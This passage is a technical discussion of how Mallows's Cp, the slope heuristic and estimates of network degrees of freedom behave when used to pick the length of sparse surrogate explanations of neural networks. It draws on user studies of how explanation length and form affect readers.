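Resampling imitates the draw of queries, which is the only source of randomness when the network is deterministic. It requires refitting the surrogate many times but no extra runs of the network. Arlot (2009), in *Model selection by resampling penalization*, studied a family of resampling penalties for data whose noise level changes with the input. In simulations with small samples, they were competitive with Cp on easy problems and much better on some harder ones, such as those with a variable noise level. The proofs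 cover only piecewise constant models, which are closer to a decision tree with its splits fixed in advance than to a linear formula, but Arlot expects the method to work much more widely.

These corrections change the size of the penalty per term, but none stops the surrogate from growing, because the penalty still levels off while nb² keeps rising with n.

### Calibrating the penalty without a variance

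The slope heuristic, which Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart proposed in 2001, might seem to avoid the whole problem, because it sets the penalty without being given σ². It starts from a criterion with an adjustable constant C:

RSS + C × p

In ordinary noisy data, each useless term reduces the squared error of the fit by about σ². While the penalty per term, C, is below σ², adding terms improves the criterion, so the selected model is very large. Once C exceeds σ², useless terms make the criterion worse, and the selected model is much smaller. The analyst raises C from zero until the model's size drops sharply, and takes that value of C as an estimate of σ². The best penalty is twice this value, so the analyst doubles C and selects a model.

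The heuristic takes its name from another version. Among large models the misfit has stopped falling, so RSS plotted against p is close to a straight line with slope −σ². The analyst measures the slope and doubles it.

In his survey, Arlot proves that the collapse happens when the noise is normal and the number of observations, n, is large enough. The candidates must include a model with n terms, which fits perfectly, and one with at most n/20 terms and a small misfit. With high probability, the chosen model then has at least 9n/10 terms when C is slightly below σ² and at most n/10 when C is slightly above it.

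If the network's output has no noise and the queries are held fixed, σ² is zero, so doubling it gives no penalty. In practice the procedure would still find a collapse. The perfect model has an RSS of zero and a penalty of Cn, so a smaller candidate beats it once C exceeds that candidate's residual variance, RSS/(n − p). With 120 features and 2,000 queries, the perfect model has 2,000 terms and no other model has more than 121. The collapse therefore comes at the lowest residual variance among the surrogates, which usually belongs to the reference model or one nearly as large. Doubling that variance gives Cp's penalty or something very close to it.

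The version that measures the slope gives a different but no better answer. In the example with coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, going from 60 features to 120 lowers RSS by an average of 1.03 per feature with 200 queries, 1.27 with 2,000 and 3.74 with 20,000. The misfit variance is 1 in all three cases. The decline beyond 1 per feature comes from small but real effects, which violate the assumption that the misfit has stopped falling.

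With 20,000 queries, the larger penalty cuts the surrogate from 100 features to 51. With more queries, the surrogate levels off at 60 features, but this limit depends on where the analyst measures the slope. Starting from 90 features instead of 60 would raise the limit to 73. Arlot warns that the result depends on which models count as large enough, and suggests calculating the constant in several ways. If the values disagree, he considers a completely different method, such as cross-validation, a good option.

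## What happens when the reference model is wrong or fits perfectly

Cp takes its error variance from the reference model, so a poor reference affects the score of every surrogate. Let k be the number of terms in the reference, and let D be the amount by which a smaller surrogate's residual sum of squares exceeds the reference's. The reference's own RSS divided by σ̂² is n − k, so the formula for Cp becomes

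Cp = D/σ̂² + 2p − k

When the surrogate's terms are a subset of the reference's, D is the sum over the queries of the squared differences between the two models' fitted values. Cp therefore measures how far a surrogate is from its reference, and anything both models miss does not contribute to D. The reference's Cp always equals its number of terms, as with the full cement model. *Focused Relative Risk Information Criterion for Variable Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) also derives this result.

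### A network that multiplies two inputs

Suppose a network outputs the product of two inputs, x1 and x2, each either −1 or 1. An analyst runs 40 queries, ten for each combination. The output is 1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ, so neither input has an effect on average. Least squares therefore sets every coefficient to zero, so RSS is 40 for every linear surrogate.

If the reference is the linear model with both inputs, σ̂² is 40/37, or about 1.08. The intercept alone then has a Cp of 37 − 40 + 2 = −1. Adding one input raises Cp to 1, and adding both raises it to 3. The intercept-only surrogate therefore has the lowest score, even though it predicts zero for every input and explains none of the variation. Mallows's plot doesn't reveal the problem either, because all three points lie on or below the line Cp = p.

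The ranking is correct, since neither input helps a linear formula. But an analyst would get the same three scores from a network represented perfectly apart from random noise, so they can't use Cp to distinguish the two cases.

Adding the product to the reference model reduces its residuals to zero, so σ̂² is zero and Cp is undefined. If the output also depends very slightly on something outside the reference, leaving a residual variance of 0.0001, the intercept-only model's Cp is about 40/0.0001, or 400,000.

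| Surrogate | p | Variation explained | Cp, linear reference | Cp, reference with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intercept | 1 | 0% | −1 | about 400,000 |
| intercept, x1 | 2 | 0% | 1 | about 400,000 |
| intercept, x1, x2 | 3 | 0% | 3 | about 400,000 |
| intercept, product | 2 | nearly 100% | about −36 | about 2 |

A penalty of 2 per term makes no practical difference next to 400,000, so any surrogate with the product beats any surrogate without it, however many terms each has.

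The −36 in the last row is the score of a surrogate outside the linear reference. A surrogate inside the reference can't score below 2p − k, which is 1 for two terms here, so a score as low as −36 shows that the reference is missing something important. An analyst would see that score only after thinking to try the product.

### Other choices of reference

The usual reference, which LassoLarsIC also uses, is a linear model with all the given features. Because networks are rarely linear, this model usually violates the assumption that the reference can represent the true means.

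This does less harm than one might expect if the analyst cares about new queries, because the misfit in σ̂² then stands in for the missing noise. Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, derive a formula for the gap between a linear model's average errors on new and fitted queries when the inputs are random. The formula has the same form as Takeuchi's penalty. For the surrogate with both inputs, the gap is 0.15 per query, and the Cp penalty with the linear reference, 2pσ̂²/n, is 0.16.

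Adding interactions to the reference model can make it correct, but the penalty then nearly disappears. With a σ̂² of 0.0001, the penalty for the same surrogate is 0.000015 per query, about 10,000 times too small to account for error on new queries. The smallest coefficient that Cp keeps falls from 0.23 to 0.0022. If the analyst drew the 40 queries at random instead of balancing them, the estimated coefficient of x1 would vary between draws with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so Cp would include x1 by chance almost every time.

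Cp omits the additional error that a surrogate makes at new inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, split this error into excess bias and excess variance, and prove that neither can be negative for least squares. In the product example, nearly all of this additional error is excess bias, because a linear surrogate fits the product's accidental correlations with x1 and x2, and these correlations change with each draw of queries.

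The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with their order. Forty words have 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, so 2,000 queries are enough to fit a reference model with every pair but not one with every triple. If a network outputs the product of three inputs, a reference with all the pairs fails just as the linear reference did for a product of two. The reference with all the pairs has seven terms, and the intercept-only model gets a Cp of −5.

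If the network were used as the reference model, it would fit its own outputs perfectly and leave no residuals. This would violate the assumption of a positive error variance, and computing Cp would again require dividing by zero. The analyst could set σ² by hand, but that would mean choosing how much fidelity a term must add to be kept, which Cp was supposed to determine.

A linear model with as many independent features as queries also leaves no residuals. This perfect fit gives no information about the network, because least squares with n independent terms can reproduce any n numbers, including random ones. RSS and n − k are both zero, so σ̂² is 0/0. This breaks the assumption that some observations are left over for estimating the variance, so scikit-learn's *LassoLarsIC* needs the user to supply the variance in this case.

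Long texts and images can easily have more features than queries. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features if each pixel is a feature. KernelSHAP's default budget would then be 102,400 queries, which is enough, but an analyst who could run only 5,000 would have far too few. Grouping pixels into patches, as LIME does, avoids the problem but makes the explanation coarser. σ̂² becomes unreliable even when there are slightly fewer features than queries. With 2,000 queries and 1,990 features plus an intercept, only nine degrees of freedom remain, and the standard error of σ̂² is about 47% of its value if the residuals are roughly normal.

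*On optimality of Mallows model averaging* (2023) describes two other ways to estimate the variance when the reference model fits perfectly. One uses a smaller reference, with perhaps half as many terms as observations. Its σ̂² includes the effects of the omitted features, so it works well only if the analyst knows in advance which features matter least. The other sorts the observations by a single input and averages half the squared differences between neighbouring responses. This method needs an input with a natural order, and it also fails when the network is deterministic. If the output equals the input, 1,000 evenly spaced queries between 0 and 1 give a variance of about 0.0000005, and the estimate moves closer to zero as queries are added.

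### Sparse models fitted to the original labels

An analyst could instead fit the sparse model to the original labels, such as recorded house prices, and use the network only as the reference. The sparse model is then no longer a surrogate in the strict sense, because it predicts the data and not the network's outputs. But labels usually contain real random error, so σ² has its textbook meaning, and a flexible network is a plausible choice for the large model that Cp needs. The estimate would be

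σ̂² = RSS of the network / (n − df)

where df is the network's degrees of freedom. For least squares this is the number of terms, but nobody can read it off a network's architecture.

Even if df were known, the estimate of σ² could still be biased. The optimism formula implies that the network's expected RSS is nσ², plus the total squared error of its fitted values, minus 2σ² × df. This equals (n − df)σ² only if the total squared error is σ² × df. Least squares with all the necessary terms meets this condition, but a network whose training shrinks its weights may have more or less error.

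The network's σ̂² is undefined if the network fits its training labels exactly, even if it predicts new cases very well. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) shows that df is then exactly n, as it is for a regression with as many terms as observations, because each fitted value is the label itself. The residual sum of squares and n − df are therefore both zero, so σ̂² is 0/0.

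Patil and colleagues propose a different measure of degrees of freedom, which matches a model to the least-squares regression with the same gap between training error and error on new data. In one of their examples, with 100 observations and up to 300 features, the classical df rises to 100 and stays there. A version of the new measure falls again beyond 100 features, because the fitted function becomes smoother between the data points. The new measure describes complexity better, but it doesn't make σ̂² usable, because the RSS is still zero.

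### Estimating a network's degrees of freedom

Degrees of freedom measure how strongly fitted values follow the labels, so researchers can estimate them by changing the labels and retraining. Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, do it like this:

1. Train the network and record its predictions.
2. Draw a random number with mean zero and variance 1 for each label, multiply it by 0.00001, and add the result to the label.
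3. Retrain with the same starting weights and the same order of data, and record the new predictions.
4. Multiply the change in each prediction by the random number for its label, add up the products, and divide by 0.00001.

The random numbers are independent, so the effect of one label on another's prediction averages out, leaving only the effect of each label on its own prediction. Gao and Jojic found that one retraining was usually enough.

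Gao and Jojic tried the method on a small network that computes exclusive or, which is the product example with different numbers for the inputs and outputs. The network had nine parameters but only four degrees of freedom. There are only four distinct inputs, so the network has at most four fitted values to adjust. Gao and Jojic attribute the result to symmetries among the weights, which is a more complicated explanation. With 40 noisy labels, an analyst who counted parameters would divide the RSS by 31 instead of 36 and get a σ̂² that is 16% too high.

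In deeper networks trained on synthetic data, they found roughly one degree of freedom per 100 parameters. They then ranked networks by AIC, using degrees of freedom in place of the parameter count, and compared these rankings with those from five-fold cross-validation. The rank correlations were between 0.985 and 0.994 on three data sets. When AIC used the parameter count, the correlations were negative, from −0.67 to −0.95.

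McInerney and Burke (2024), in *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection*, nevertheless count every parameter, because they found that effective degrees of freedom penalised redundant networks too lightly. Their goal differs from Gao and Jojic's, since they use BIC to recover the smallest adequate structure for small tabular data sets. Counting every parameter rarely works for computing σ̂² with a large network, because n minus the count is often negative.

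Another approach for yes-or-no labels is to flip some of them between 0 and 1. Hauenstein, Dormann and Wood (2016), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using Generalised Degrees of Freedom*, found this unreliable because their estimates for neural networks varied by a factor of two depending on how many labels they flipped at once. Even for continuous data with 250 points, a stable estimate took about 25,000 fits, compared with 1,000 for cross-validation. They recommend repeating ten-fold cross-validation more than 100 times instead.

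### Two measures of a network's complexity

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, are more favourable to flipping labels. In most of their tests, they flip a tenth of the labels, retrain the network, and repeat this until they have flipped every label once. After many rounds, they regress each case's prediction on its label and add up the slopes. They compare the total with the network's log-likelihood on its training data minus its log-likelihood under cross-validation. If AIC and cross-validation agree, this difference is the effective number of parameters.

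Their first simulations used 200 random labels unrelated to the inputs. The table shows four of the networks, all with the weakest of three penalties on large weights.

| Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | Label flipping | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 2 | 9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 continuous | 2 | 9 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| 8 continuous | 2 | 21 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178.4 | 403.6 |

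With continuous inputs, even label flipping gives more degrees of freedom than the network has parameters, whereas Gao and Jojic found fewer in deeper networks. The parameter count can evidently be too low or too high as an estimate of the degrees of freedom. With 178 degrees of freedom for 200 labels, changing a label moves its own prediction, on average, by about 89% of the change. Strengthening the weight penalty tenfold reduced the values in the last row to 116 and 149.

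In further simulations, Zhou and Landsittel compared random labels with labels generated by a network of the same form as the one they fitted. They expected the two measures to be closer together for the network-generated labels, and this was usually so. With 200 cases, ten inputs, ten hidden units and the weakest weight penalty, the cross-validation measure was 224 lower for the network-generated labels than for the random ones, while the label-flipping measure was 1.6 higher. With 1,000 cases, both measures were higher for the network-generated labels, by 58 and 102 respectively.

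They also analysed 189 births, using eight characteristics of the mother to predict low birth weight. Among networks with ten hidden units and the weakest penalty, the best by cross-validation used only the mother's weight and her history of premature labour. It had 9.3 degrees of freedom by label flipping and 8.8 by cross-validation. The network with all eight predictors had 125 by label flipping and 270 by cross-validation. Using that network as the reference would give an n − df of 64 with label flipping and −81 with cross-validation, and the negative value would make the estimated variance negative.

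Zhou and Landsittel conclude that the measures agree only when the model describes the data well. They prefer label flipping when the model is misspecified, because it doesn't depend on a correct likelihood and varied much less between runs. But their cases look more like overfitting than misspecification, since a network can represent a constant probability, and the network with eight predictors can give six of them zero weight.

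Patil and colleagues' distinction between old and new inputs probably explains more of the divergence. Label flipping measures how closely predictions follow labels at the same inputs, so it can hardly exceed n. Cross-validation tests the network on unseen inputs, where an overfitted network can be confidently wrong, and the log-likelihood penalizes such errors very heavily. Label flipping therefore suits Cp better, because Cp estimates error at the old inputs.

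The disagreement with Hauenstein and colleagues may come from how many labels were flipped. Zhou and Landsittel checked that their estimates were stable when they flipped between 0.5% and 10% of the labels, whereas Hauenstein and colleagues tried much larger shares. Even if label flipping is reliable in the lower range, it requires retraining the network many times, which would take a great deal of computation for a large one.

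### Held-out residuals and absolute fidelity

When a network fits its training labels exactly, the noise variance can be estimated from held-out data instead of the network's residuals. The analyst trains the network on part of the data and uses its mean squared error on the rest as σ̂², which doesn't require degrees of freedom. Some networks fit every training label and still predict new cases with little error beyond the noise, so their estimate is close to σ². For other networks, the estimate is too high by the part of the mean squared error that isn't due to noise, so Cp drops too many terms.

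Held-out residuals are less useful when the sparse model is a surrogate for the network's outputs. In the product example, the linear reference has a mean squared error of 1 on new queries, instead of the 1.08 estimated from its residuals. The three Cp values become 2, 4 and 6, and the intercept-only model still has the lowest. If the reference includes the product, its held-out error is zero, so Cp is still undefined. Held-out residuals do give a usable variance when features outnumber queries, if the analyst fits the oversized reference with shrinkage. But an analyst with fresh queries could test each surrogate on them instead.

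Leave-one-out error, which needs no reference model, is 1.05, 1.11 and 1.17 per query for the three linear surrogates. The network's outputs have a variance of 1, so an analyst can see that all three are useless. When the product term is added to the surrogate, the error falls to zero, and calculating it involves no division by zero. Rosset and Tibshirani also use leave-one-out residuals to add an estimate of excess bias to Cp. Their simulations suggest that the corrected Cp is slightly better than leave-one-out error. scikit-learn's *Lasso model selection* recommends cross-validation as the safe strategy because it also works when features outnumber observations.

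Anyone who uses Cp should also report the surrogate's R² on fresh queries. An R² of zero would show that the intercept-only surrogate explains none of the variation in the network's output. It would not show that the missing term is a product, and someone would still have to decide what R² is high enough.

A surrogate can also have a high R² and still omit something important. Suppose a network outputs 3x1 + x1x2. Changing x2 from −1 to 1 raises the output by 2 when x1 is 1 and lowers it by 2 when x1 is −1. A surrogate with x1 alone reproduces 90% of the variation, but a reader would conclude from it that x2 has no effect. Including the product in the reference model would reveal the omission, but the reference's residual variance would then be zero. Cp divides by that variance, so the analyst would have to decide without Cp whether the missing 10% matters.

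## Searching many subsets, and whether counting terms measures readability

An analyst who uses Cp to choose the length of a surrogate relies on the 2p both to correct for the error in estimating each coefficient and to represent the effort of reading another term. Mallows derived it only as a correction for estimation error, and it is the right correction only if the analyst chose the terms before seeing the responses.

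### Picking the lowest Cp

Software usually calculates Cp or AIC for many candidates and returns the one with the lowest value. Mallows found no support for this practice in his results. He worked out how well it performs when the features are uncorrelated and there are enough data to treat σ² as known. In that case, minimizing Cp keeps every term whose t-statistic exceeds √2 in absolute value, including 15.73% of useless features.

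When features have small real effects, the minimum-Cp rule can produce a larger error than keeping every term. A term that is always included adds 1 to the expected total error J through its estimation error. Under the minimum-Cp rule, a term adds less than 1 on average only if its true coefficient is within 0.78 standard errors of zero. The average addition peaks at 1.65 for a coefficient 1.88 standard errors from zero, because the rule drops such a term about 32% of the time and each omission adds about 3.5 to J. If every coefficient were this size, the rule's error would be 165% of the full model's. A stricter rule can do worse, and the error with a 5% significance test can reach 246% of the full model's.

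In the word-deletion example with 1,000 queries, the worst case is a word that shifts the predicted probability by about 1.2 percentage points. The comparison with the full model matters less here than in forecasting, because nobody would read the full model. The bigger risk is that a reader treats a word's presence or absence in the surrogate as a fact about the network.

Mallows also tested a ten-variable data set that Gorman and Toman had studied in 1966. He counted a subset as adequate if a joint confidence region for all the coefficients included a point where the coefficients of the omitted variables were zero. Of the 58 subsets for which Gorman and Toman had calculated Cp, 39 were adequate, each with six to nine variables. He concluded that the data did not clearly show which variables mattered most. Someone who saw only the subset with the lowest Cp would not have known this.

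Mallows (1995) studied Cp-plots for regressions with many variables and many weak effects, which is probably usual for a network. He gave a formula for estimating the risk of the minimum-Cp rule in a particular data set.

### How a search uses up degrees of freedom

Suppose none of the 40 words in a post has any effect, and the analyst keeps the one with the largest t-statistic. For a word chosen in advance, t² averages 1, and the word uses one degree of freedom. The largest of 40 independent values of t² averages about 6.1, so the selected word uses about six degrees of freedom. The correct penalty is twice that, about 12, but Cp adds only 2.

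Searching adds degrees of freedom because it makes the fitted values follow the responses more closely. If the responses change, a fit that uses a fixed word can only change that word's coefficient, while a search can also switch to a word that fits the new responses better.

Statisticians call the covariance definition "generalised degrees of freedom" when they apply it to procedures like this. *Evaluation of Generalized Degrees of Freedom for Sparse Estimation by Replica Method* (Sakata, 2016) derives it for several methods of selecting features. For a method that adds a fixed penalty per nonzero coefficient, as Cp does, it equals the number of terms kept plus an extra amount for the jump at the threshold, where a coefficient goes from zero to its full least-squares value. The lasso has no such jump because its coefficients grow gradually from zero, so counting its terms gives the right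 degrees of freedom.

At Cp's threshold of √2, a useless feature adds 0.572 degrees of freedom, of which 0.157 comes from the expected number of terms and 0.415 from the jump. Sakata's formula is generally only an approximation for this type of penalty, but it matches a direct calculation when the features are uncorrelated.

With 100 useless features and an intercept, the surrogate with the lowest Cp has 16.7 terms on average but 58.2 degrees of freedom. Its Cp averages about −25, while the total error that Cp is supposed to estimate averages 58. A surrogate with only the intercept would have an error of 1. The Cp of a selected surrogate can therefore be a very poor measure of its accuracy.

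The statistician Steven Gilmour proposed an adjustment and a test. The adjustment corrects a smaller bias, which arises because Cp divides by an estimate of σ². With normal errors, this makes the Cp of an adequate model slightly larger than p on average. If the reference model has k terms, Mallows's formulas imply that the excess is

2(k − p) / (n − k − 2)

Subtracting this adjustment from Cp gives a statistic whose expected value is exactly p. For the cement data, it lowers the Cp of the model with x1 and x2 from 2.7 to 2.0, and that of the model with x1, x2 and x4 from 3.0 to 2.7. With 2,000 queries and 41 terms in the reference model, the adjustment is never more than 0.04, so it hardly matters for most surrogates.

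Gilmour's test is more useful. It checks whether the model with the lowest Cp is really better than a simpler one, and Gilmour provides tables for it. An ordinary t-test would be misleading because it ignores the search. In the example with 40 useless words, the best word would pass a 5% t-test 87% of the time. To keep false positives at 5%, the threshold for the t-statistic would have to be about 3.2 instead of the usual 1.96. Gilmour's test also makes the shorter surrogate the default, which suits an explanation.

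### Different surrogates with nearly the same Cp

Correlated features cause problems even when all of them affect the output. Suppose a network scores loan applications, and its output is 0.5 × income + 0.5 × savings, plus a misfit with a variance of 1. Both features are standardised, and their correlation across the queries is 0.95. With 40 queries and a known misfit variance, the average Cp values are as follows.

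| Surrogate | p | Average Cp | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| intercept | 1 | 40.0 | neither feature matters |
| intercept, income | 2 | 3.0 | only income matters |
| intercept, savings | 2 | 3.0 | only savings matter |
| intercept, income, savings | 3 | 3.0 | both matter |

Three of the surrogates have the same Cp on average, but in any one set of queries, chance determines which has the lowest. If the misfit behaves like normal noise, a surrogate with just one of the two features has the lowest Cp about 98% of the time, and either feature is equally likely to be the one included. Two analysts could study the same network and reach opposite conclusions about which feature it uses, although their surrogates would predict its output almost equally well.

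With 1,000 queries, Cp would nearly always keep both features, which would solve this problem. But a surrogate chosen by Cp keeps getting longer as queries accumulate, and new near-ties can appear among the weaker features.

Near-ties are common even without strong correlations. Mallows considered two adequate models that are identical except for one term each. If those two terms are uncorrelated, the difference between the models' Cp values has a standard deviation of 2. A gap of one or two units is therefore weak evidence for choosing one surrogate over another of the same length.

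### Selections that change between runs

Researchers have found the same instability in LIME and SHAP. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran LIME on a photograph that an image network had identified as a Bernese mountain dog. The running time grew in proportion to the number of queries, so an application that needed an answer within 20 seconds could make only about 100 queries. Three runs of that size produced noticeably different lists of the four most important image patches, although only the random perturbations differed between runs.

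Zhao and colleagues make the explanations more consistent by combining the queries with prior estimates, for instance from explanations of similar images. For a single feature, the result is a weighted average of the two. If they have equal weight, the variation between runs falls by half, because the prior stays the same. They also report higher fidelity than LIME. But a wrong prior would make the explanations consistently wrong, so agreement between runs doesn't show that they are correct.

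A test can instead show how much of a ranking to believe. Goldwasser and Hooker take a finished explanation and test whether the top feature outranks all the others, then move on to the second feature and so on, stopping at the first failure. They explained 30 predictions from each of five neural network classifiers and repeated every explanation 50 times. On a data set of German credit applicants, with the procedure's error rate set at 5%, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions. The tests are somewhat conservative, so some of the unconfirmed top features were probably right.

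Their sample-size formula shows why some rankings are hard to confirm. Suppose two features have importance scores of 0.05 and 0.04, and the individual samples behind each score have a standard deviation of 0.1. Telling them apart at the 5% level takes about 770 samples per feature. If the scores differed by only 0.001, it would take about 77,000.

A confirmed ranking shows which features come first, but not how many to include in the explanation. The fourth feature's rank may be well established even though its effect is too small to matter.

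### Showing all the good surrogates

Mallows thought Cp was most valuable for helping a statistician recognise ambiguities in the data. He suggested identifying the terms that appear in every subset that fits reasonably well, and fitting those terms by least squares. He would shrink the remaining coefficients towards zero instead of keeping or dropping them outright.

This works well for the cement data. Every model in the earlier table with a Cp close to its p contains x1 and at least one of x2 and x4. A fair summary is that x1 is needed together with x2 or x4, which are strongly correlated and can largely replace each other.

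In the loan example, however, the three good surrogates share only the intercept. A list of shared terms would leave out both income and savings, even though dropping both raises Cp from 3 to 40. The analyst should therefore also report groups of terms from which a good surrogate needs at least one, such as "income or savings".

Shrinkage handles this case better than selection. When features are highly correlated, the form of ridge regression that Mallows studied pulls their coefficients towards a common average, which here would correctly give income and savings similar weights. With four or more uncorrelated features, choosing the amount of shrinkage by his ridge version of Cp gives a lower expected error than the full model, which the minimum-Cp rule for subsets does not guarantee. But ridge regression keeps every term, so it improves accuracy without shortening the explanation.

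Showing the whole plot also has practical limits. Nobody can plot 2⁴⁰ subsets, and LassoLarsIC evaluates only one sequence of candidates, so it could miss the surrogate with savings if income enters first. An analyst would need a program that searches for many good subsets. The reader would then have to compare several surrogates, which takes more effort than reading one.

### What user studies have found about length

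People seem to find shorter explanations easier to understand. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) describes a study in which 130 people each saw two explanations for why a program had scheduled meetings at certain times. The explanations cited people's preferences, and an explanation's length was the number of preferences it cited. After exclusions, 64.1% of the group that compared lengths two and three found the shorter explanation easier to understand, as did 81.0% of the group that compared lengths two and four. The study measured opinions, so it can't show whether people understood the shorter explanations better.

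In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured people's performance with linear formulas, the form most surrogates take. Their four experiments had 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions on ordinary apartments, so the comparison separates the effect of the formula's length from that of its accuracy.

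People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

Both models overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, participants who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual layout nearly eliminated the difference, so the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. A short surrogate can evidently be easy to simulate without helping people notice errors, even though noticing errors is often why they want an explanation.

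Longer explanations can also make people too confident. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people explanations of language models' answers in three lengths. The longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. The study used paragraphs, not formulas, but a surrogate with 30 terms might have a similar effect.

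Some evidence supports a particular limit. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues argued for at most 32 concepts in an explanation of an image. The largest group of their participants preferred fewer than 16, and accuracy was highest with no more than eight. SHAP's newer default of at most ten features is slightly above eight.

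### Terms that take different amounts of effort

Cp adds the same penalty for every term, but readers find some terms harder than others. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how long people took to apply sets of rules. The study recruited 900 people and analysed responses from the 367 who passed practice questions and met its other criteria. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

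Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, each extra item in a rule's conclusion added about two, and each newly defined concept added about six. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. People were also faster when a rule spelled out a combination of conditions than when it referred to the combination by a name defined elsewhere. Giving a combination of features its own name can therefore reduce the number of terms in a surrogate while making it slower to read.

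Two models with similar counts can also differ in how much each item contains. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares a method that averages 120 components with RuleFit, an older method that averages 131. A RuleFit rule typically combines three or four conditions, more than a component of the newer method. The paper acknowledges that counting components understates the difference in reading load.

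The form of an explanation affects how much it helps people, even when the number of features is fixed. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six attributes each. They showed 340 people surrogate explanations that used linear weights, a decision tree or both. Across 27,600 trials, weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most with the mushrooms. Trees were also harder to apply from memory than when people could see them. A criterion that counted attributes would have rated all these explanations as equally complex.

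Layout also has an effect. *Less or More* (2025), a study of recommendations on very small screens, found that unstructured explanations increased the time people took to act more than twice as much as structured ones did.

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, simplified a classifier for loan defaults from an equation with 42 features to a rule with seven. They also compared several ways of presenting the same features. Suppose three features have exponents of 1.4, −0.9 and −0.4. A scorecard replaces each with a yes-or-no condition and assigns 5, 3 and 1 points, while a tally gives every condition one point. All three forms have three features, but the tally requires only counting. In their human assessment, simpler forms seemed easier to read, but finance professionals and AI researchers had different preferences, so no single penalty per term could match both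 groups.

### Whether two units per term means anything to a reader

Cp's penalty of 2 per term corrects for random error, in units of σ², and does not measure the effort of reading the term. Mallows's derivation gives no way to convert squared error into reading time.

Cp may be right to apply the same penalty to every term, but the size of that penalty doesn't reflect how long a term takes to read. Lage and colleagues did summarise their results with a constant number of seconds per line, for explanations of two to ten lines. But if an analyst runs ten times as many queries, a term needs only a tenth of the gain in fidelity per query to justify including it, though it takes just as long to read. Other statistical measures don't solve this either. Description length, for example, counts the bits needed to identify a feature, and a rare feature isn't necessarily harder to understand.

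### Applying the two limits one after the other

The better defence of Cp is that an analyst can handle readability separately. They can use Cp to find how many terms the queries support, set a limit on how many the reader can take in, and use the smaller number. If the reader can manage eight terms and Cp selects four, the surrogate has four. If Cp selects 100, the surrogate has eight, and the analyst reports how much fidelity the other 92 would have added.

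This works, but Cp then often has little effect on the explanation's length. In the earlier network, with coefficients of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on and a misfit variance of 1, Cp admits the eighth feature at 128 queries if we ignore sampling error. With more queries than that, a reader's limit of eight features sets the length. Stopping at eight loses little, since eight features reproduce 58% of the variation in the network's output and 100 reproduce 62%.

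If the reader wants a limited number of features, the analyst should search for the best surrogate within that limit instead of shortening the one with the lowest Cp. Suppose a network adds income and savings, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the analyst also has a slightly inaccurate measure of their sum. The best two-feature surrogate uses income and savings, and it is exact. Dropping either feature leaves a surrogate that reproduces half of the variation in the network's output, whereas the measure of the sum would reproduce nearly all of it on its own.

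That search also uses extra degrees of freedom, so the surrogate's Cp will look too good, and its fidelity should be measured on fresh queries. The reader's limit should be tested separately, on the task the explanation is for. An auditor looking for mistakes might need an explanation of a different length than someone who only wants to predict the network's next output, and the apartment experiments suggest that performance on one of these tasks is a poor predictor of performance on the other.
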